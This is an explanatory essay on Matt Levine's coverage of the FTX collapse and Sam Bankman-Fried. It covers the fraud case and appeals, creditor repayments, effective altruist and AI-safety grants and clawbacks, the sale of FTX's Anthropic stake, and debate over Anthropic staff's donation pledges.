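expected number of Earths = 1.02ⁿ

chance that anything survives = 0.51ⁿ

After ten rounds the expected value is 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything survives is about 1 in 840. The expected value comes from the case where you win every round and have 1,024 Earths. Cowen objected that continuing to play would eventually lead to certain ruin, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

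When Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024, he called him a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. According to a reporter in court, Kaplan also said that the customers' funds "were not his to use". Bankman-Fried's willingness to take that bet helps explain why he took such large risks, but it explains much less about why he took them with other people's money.

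Suppose someone bets $8 billion of customers' money on a fair coin, double or nothing, and plans to keep the winnings. His expected gain is $4 billion, and his customers' expected loss is $4 billion. Self-interest is enough to make that bet attractive, and plenty of traders have made it with no thought of charity. A consistent utilitarian would also have to count the customers' losses, which bring the bet's overall expected value to zero. He could call the bet good only if he assumed that a dollar did more good with his charities than with his customers, and ignored the harm that theft does to everyone who relies on an exchange's promises.

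Levine came close to discussing this subject during the trial, when he was halfway through *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried. In *SBF Was Reckless From the Start*, which Bloomberg reissued with a correction, Levine (2023) defended Lewis against reviewers who wanted more condemnation. He wrote that readers could get that anywhere, whereas Lewis wanted to explain Bankman-Fried's psychology. The headline's charge of recklessness is similar to the judge's point, and is weaker than the claim that expected-value reasoning led Bankman-Fried to commit fraud. Levine's argument about credit and false statements does not depend on any such claim.

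### Repayment and appeal

Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as Neumeister reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury, and refused to give him credit for the possibility that some victims would get money back.

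Most FTX customers got their money back. By the summer of 2026, the FTX estate, the bankrupt company under court supervision, had announced total payments of 105 per cent on customers' approved claims, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). Some claims were still in dispute. The percentage is based on crypto prices from 11 November 2022, when the market was very low. If a coin worth $100 on that day has since tripled, its owner gets $105 instead of $300.

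Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the jury should have heard that his investments were sound and that the victims would be repaid in time. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan, rejected this on 12 June 2026. It held that prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant anyone to lose money, so it did not matter how firmly he believed he could give it back. The rule makes sense because customers had agreed to hold crypto on an exchange, not to finance Alameda's venture investments. Any later gains on those investments, such as the stake in the AI company Anthropic, were luck, and the customers had carried the risk without knowing it.

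He told The Economist in October 2026 that FTX had suffered "a run on the bank". The comparison fails even on Levine's more lenient theory of the case, because a bank's depositors know that it lends out their money, while FTX had told its customers that it did not lend out theirs.

Kaplan also denied Bankman-Fried's request for a new trial. Bankman-Fried wrote the motion himself, and Kaplan refused to let him withdraw it before denying it on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). Kaplan ruled "with prejudice", which bars him from filing a similar request again, according to DL News' *Judge dismisses SBF ‘facts,’ new trial request in scathing order*.

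That left the Supreme Court, which Bankman-Fried petitioned on 10 September 2026. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he asked the justices to decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a case like his, and whether an order to forfeit $11 billion is an unconstitutional "crushing fine". His complaint about the evidence has some logic. If it makes no legal difference whether customers would get their money back, it is fair to ask why prosecutors could tell the jury how much customers had lost. The government's reply was due on 16 November, and as of late October the Court had not set a date for deciding whether to take the case.

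## What did Levine write about the charity and AI safety money, and did it change readers' views?

Levine first wrote about the charity money in November 2022, in *FTX's Balance Sheet Was Bad*. One of his six possible explanations for the missing billions was that FTX and Alameda had been funnelling customers' money into effective altruism. He mentioned charities, research on AI and pandemics, and Democratic candidates. He also pointed to a $500 million entry for Anthropic, which he called "a venture investment in an AI safety company". He added that "not cynical enough" might have been the correct answer to his question at the Crypto Summit.

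The charity and AI safety spending was too small to explain much of FTX's shortfall. FTX's foundation and related non-profits said they had donated $190 million, according to *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022). Customers were missing about $8 billion, so even if every donated dollar was theirs, the donations account for a little over 2 per cent of the shortfall. Adding the whole Anthropic purchase brings that to just under 9 per cent. Political donations would raise it somewhat, but most of the money went elsewhere.

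### The Future Fund

Much of the giving that effective altruists cared about came from the FTX Future Fund, the part of the foundation that supported work on the long-term future, including AI safety. Early in 2022 the fund said it planned to give away $100 million that year and hoped to reach $1 billion. The larger sum was almost three times the profit Bankman-Fried claimed for FTX in 2021. Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who ran the foundation, told the Associated Press in May that about five people worked there and called it "a bit shoestring."

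According to news reports after the collapse, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had given or promised $530 million to AI-related groups. But $500 million of this went to buy Anthropic shares, which leaves about $30 million in grants. FTX paid $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, between May and September 2022. The foundation gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

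The Future Fund's leaders resigned on 10 November 2022, the night before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Grants to other recipients of Bankman-Fried's money were also in doubt. ProPublica had received a third of a $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics when another of his foundations put the rest on hold.

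Groups that had already received their money could also lose it. A bankrupt company's estate can often recover gifts the company made while insolvent, even if the recipients did nothing wrong, because those gifts left less for the people it owed. Lawyers call this a clawback. A charity that received $100,000 in the spring and spent it on salaries by the autumn could still face a demand for the full amount. By contrast, FTX had received shares in Anthropic for the $500 million it invested, so the estate could sell those.

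FTX's lawyers gave a court-appointed examiner details of more than 1,200 charitable donations, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the examiner's findings. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, settled with the estate and paid back $26.8 million. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Some cases have lasted for years, and in February 2026 a judge was still ruling on whether to dismiss a suit against a small research non-profit (US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, 2026).

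In his November column, Levine described the giving only in general terms, by cause. He did not separate the Future Fund's grants from the rest, and he listed the donations alongside an investment that turned out to be worth far more than all of them.

### The Anthropic stake

Accounts differ on when FTX bought its Anthropic shares. A New York Times passage reprinted in *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024) gives 2021, while Semafor, a news site, dates the investment to the spring of 2022, when Anthropic announced the funding round. FTX held 44.5 million shares, at one time about 13.6 per cent of the company, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

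By June 2023 the estate's bankers were sounding out buyers for its Anthropic shares and debating whether to hold some back. Semafor warned that an early sale could become "one of the great missed opportunities of all time", but also that larger competitors might crush Anthropic. The estate had already sold too soon once, in March, when it accepted $96 million for its right to buy 800 million of an obscure crypto token. Within a few months that position would have been worth $730 million.

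This time the estate waited until 2024 to sell. In February its Anthropic stake was about 8 per cent, worth about $1.4 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. In March it agreed to sell roughly two thirds of the shares for $884 million. The largest buyer, the Abu Dhabi investment company ATIC, took 16,664,167 shares for $500 million, or $30 each, according to Slashdot's *FTX To Sell $884 Million of Anthropic Shares* (2024). The other buyers included Bankman-Fried's old employer, Jane Street, and the Ford Foundation. The estate later sold the rest and received $1.34 billion in all.

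Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its shares closed that day at $97.17. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) estimated that FTX's old stake would have been worth $43.3 billion. That is about 445 million shares at the closing price, ten times as many as FTX owned, so the calculation presumably allows for a ten-for-one share split. Days before the listing, Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, estimated a similar gain for the buyers.

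Much larger figures have also circulated. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied FTX's 7.84 per cent stake from 2024 by a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion, but noted that this ignored later dilution. Dilution happens when a company issues new shares. If you own 8 of a company's 100 shares and it sells 200 new ones to other people, you own 8 of 300, or 2.7 per cent. You have not necessarily lost money, because the company now has the new investors' cash, but you no longer own 8 per cent of it.

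| Date | FTX's share of Anthropic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| After the purchase | 13.6% | $500 million (price paid) |
| Sale in 2024 | 7.84% | $1.34 billion |
| First day of trading, if FTX had kept the shares | about 2.5% | $43.3 billion |

The last percentage is based on the Associated Press's figure of roughly $1.75 trillion for the value of the whole company, from *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). 7.84 per cent of that is $137 billion, more than three times the correct amount.

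In hindsight, the estate missed out on a fortune by selling in 2024, but the decision was reasonable. If the estate had kept the shares and made customers wait, it would have been gambling on their behalf, as Bankman-Fried had. The sale still brought in more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, and the money went towards repaying creditors.

### A castle and a bonus

In the 9 May 2024 issue of *Money Stuff* (2024), Levine wrote that he had always thought it would be a clever form of effective altruism to build a giant casino for crypto gambling, skim a percentage and buy mosquito nets. A "less clever — but faster?" version, he wrote, would be to steal all the money and buy the nets. He thought this was arguably closer to what Bankman-Fried had done, but still "not quite right", because FTX had recovered most of its customers' money and did not seem to have spent much of it on the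 world's poorest people.

Then he described a third version, in which the casino steals the money to buy "a castle for effective altruist philosophers". As a philosophy assignment, he suggested using utilitarianism to explain how this is good. The castle was Wytham Abbey, a 27-bedroom manor house near Oxford that Effective Ventures had bought in April 2022 for £14.9 million ($18.6 million) and was now selling. The money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, rather than from FTX. Levine quoted a Bloomberg report on this and then conceded, "Fine right FTX didn't actually buy them the castle."

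In *The Philosophers' Stolen Castle* (2024), published three days later, a blogger quoted Levine's casino passage, left out his concession, and told readers that Bankman-Fried's donations had bought the house. One blog post is little evidence about Levine's readers as a whole, but the mistake is easy to make when the joke comes before the concession. The purchase did need defending, since $18.6 million spent on mosquito nets would save about 4,100 people at GiveWell's estimate of $4,500 a life. But Effective Ventures owed that defence to its donors, because FTX's customers had not paid for the house.

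In *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism*, published on 22 January 2026, Levine described FTX as a wildly lucrative business "with a distinctive charitable mission", run sloppily by inexperienced young people. The column's first heading, "'The' vs. 'a'", apparently refers to a court fight that week over $650,000. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former Jane Street trader, had helped with FTX's charitable giving, and part of his bonus was to go to charity. In 2025 he wanted to send it to Manifold for Charity, a non-profit linked to a prediction market, and accused the trust that now runs the FTX estate of a "vendetta" for opposing him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025). He later chose 1Day Sooner, which promotes medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines faster.

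The trust objected to that too. Its lawyers argued that he was entitled to name "the" effective altruist charity, had already done so, and could not pick another, according to the crypto writer jk in *FTX, Dead for 3 Years, Donates $650,000*. On 20 January, Judge Karen Owens ruled that the trust had no credible basis for its objection (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group*, 2026). She said its efforts had harmed everyone involved, and the trust faced sanctions, according to Sullivan's *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (2026). Two days after the ruling, the trust gave notice that it would appeal (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay*, 2026).

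### Did Levine change anyone's mind?

Levine's coverage reached both financial readers and effective altruists. Roberts (2022) wrote in *FTX’s balance sheet from hell*, a Fortune newsletter, that the balance sheet caused amazement in financial circles, "especially after Bloomberg's Matt Levine highlighted its many bizarre attributes". *Sadly FTX*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated his warning that anyone who looked at the balance sheet for too long would go insane. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime donor to effective altruist causes, recommended Levine's coverage in *If Professional Investors Missed This* (2022).

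These readers read Levine to understand FTX's accounts, and none of them said he had changed their view of effective altruism. Nobody seems to have surveyed Money Stuff's readers, or people in finance generally, about the movement before and after the collapse. Even if a survey had found a fall in support, it would be hard to separate Levine's influence from that of the trial, Michael Lewis's book and the rest of the news.

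Levine fairly explained earning to give, and called the honest version of the casino "very neat and utilitarian". But he kept returning to the idea through Bankman-Fried and the same joke. Readers who knew effective altruism only from these columns could easily think it was something crypto people did with other people's money, and would have learned much less about what the Future Fund paid for.

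### The movement's reply

As FTX collapsed, William MacAskill, who had been an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, wrote on Twitter that if FTX's leaders had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He noted that he and others had written for years against the idea that the ends justify the means. He wrote of the goodwill FTX had gained from effective altruist ideas, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." He also admitted that he had probably been wrong to think worries about the misuse of those ideas were speculative.

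Moskovitz, one of the movement's largest donors, was harsher. He wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient excuse, and added, "Either is bad." *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"* quotes the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews, who blamed a "deeply immature and myopic" culture rather than earning to give or billionaire donors.

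The philosopher Leif Wenar blamed earning to give. In a Wired essay, quoted in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, he argued that someone who thinks every moment should maximise profit will never spend money on "boring grown-up things like auditors and a chief financial officer". The essay came out around the time of Bankman-Fried's sentencing and spread widely. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew soon published a reply. Schliesser (2024) called it "rather sensible" in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*.

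Wenar's argument helps explain FTX's chaotic records, but bookkeeping costs far less than losing a company, so anyone maximising profit for more than a few months should want it. The argument also does not explain why FTX secretly exempted Alameda from its own rules. Moskovitz's point is harder to answer. MacAskill was right that the movement's leading writers had condemned this kind of reasoning, but a person can adopt a philosophy's goal and ignore its warnings. Caroline Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried did not think rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" could be justified within utilitarianism. Her testimony suggests that the published warnings influenced him little, though it does not prove that his philosophy caused the fraud.

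People also disagreed about what the movement should have noticed. Kaufman thought that most of the supposed red flags were obvious only in hindsight, since professional investors had also missed the fraud. But some of Alameda's early staff had left in 2018, at least partly over concerns about Bankman-Fried's business ethics, according to the husband of one of them. Effective altruists were better placed than most investors to hear about this. Still, people could distrust Bankman-Fried without knowing that he was taking customers' deposits. One small crypto trader told a friend in August 2022 that Bankman-Fried came across as "a bit evil", and then lost most of his savings on FTX.

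### Anthropic's donors

In 2026 effective altruists began to discuss another possible influx of money, this time from Anthropic's staff. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer, an AI news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), put that at about $37.8 billion at Anthropic's February valuation in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Each co-founder owns roughly 240 million shares, according to *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* (Kanchwala, 2026). At the closing price on the first day of trading, the pledges would be worth about $131 billion, nearly 700 times what FTX's foundation and its related non-profits said they had donated.

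Kaufman told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations that Anthropic's employees had made from shares they had earned legitimately. But clawbacks were only half of the problem in 2022. Charities had to return money they had already received, and they had also made plans around grants that never came. Anthropic's shares are backed by real products and revenue, which FTX's home-made tokens were not, but their price can still fall, and the pledges are not legally binding. A charity that hires staff this year because of a pledge could find that the money never arrives, as the Future Fund's grantees did.

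This money also creates a conflict of interest unrelated to fraud, because some of the non-profits that could receive it evaluate AI companies, including Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the groups that might review its safety claims. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Several other AI safety groups have published no policy on donations from AI companies' employees.

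Although Wenar has criticized effective altruism, he told Transformer that he expects Anthropic's staff to mostly keep their promises. He would like them to spend the money on improving their own industry, which they understand. But he doubts they can resist its competitive pressures unless something holds all the companies to account.
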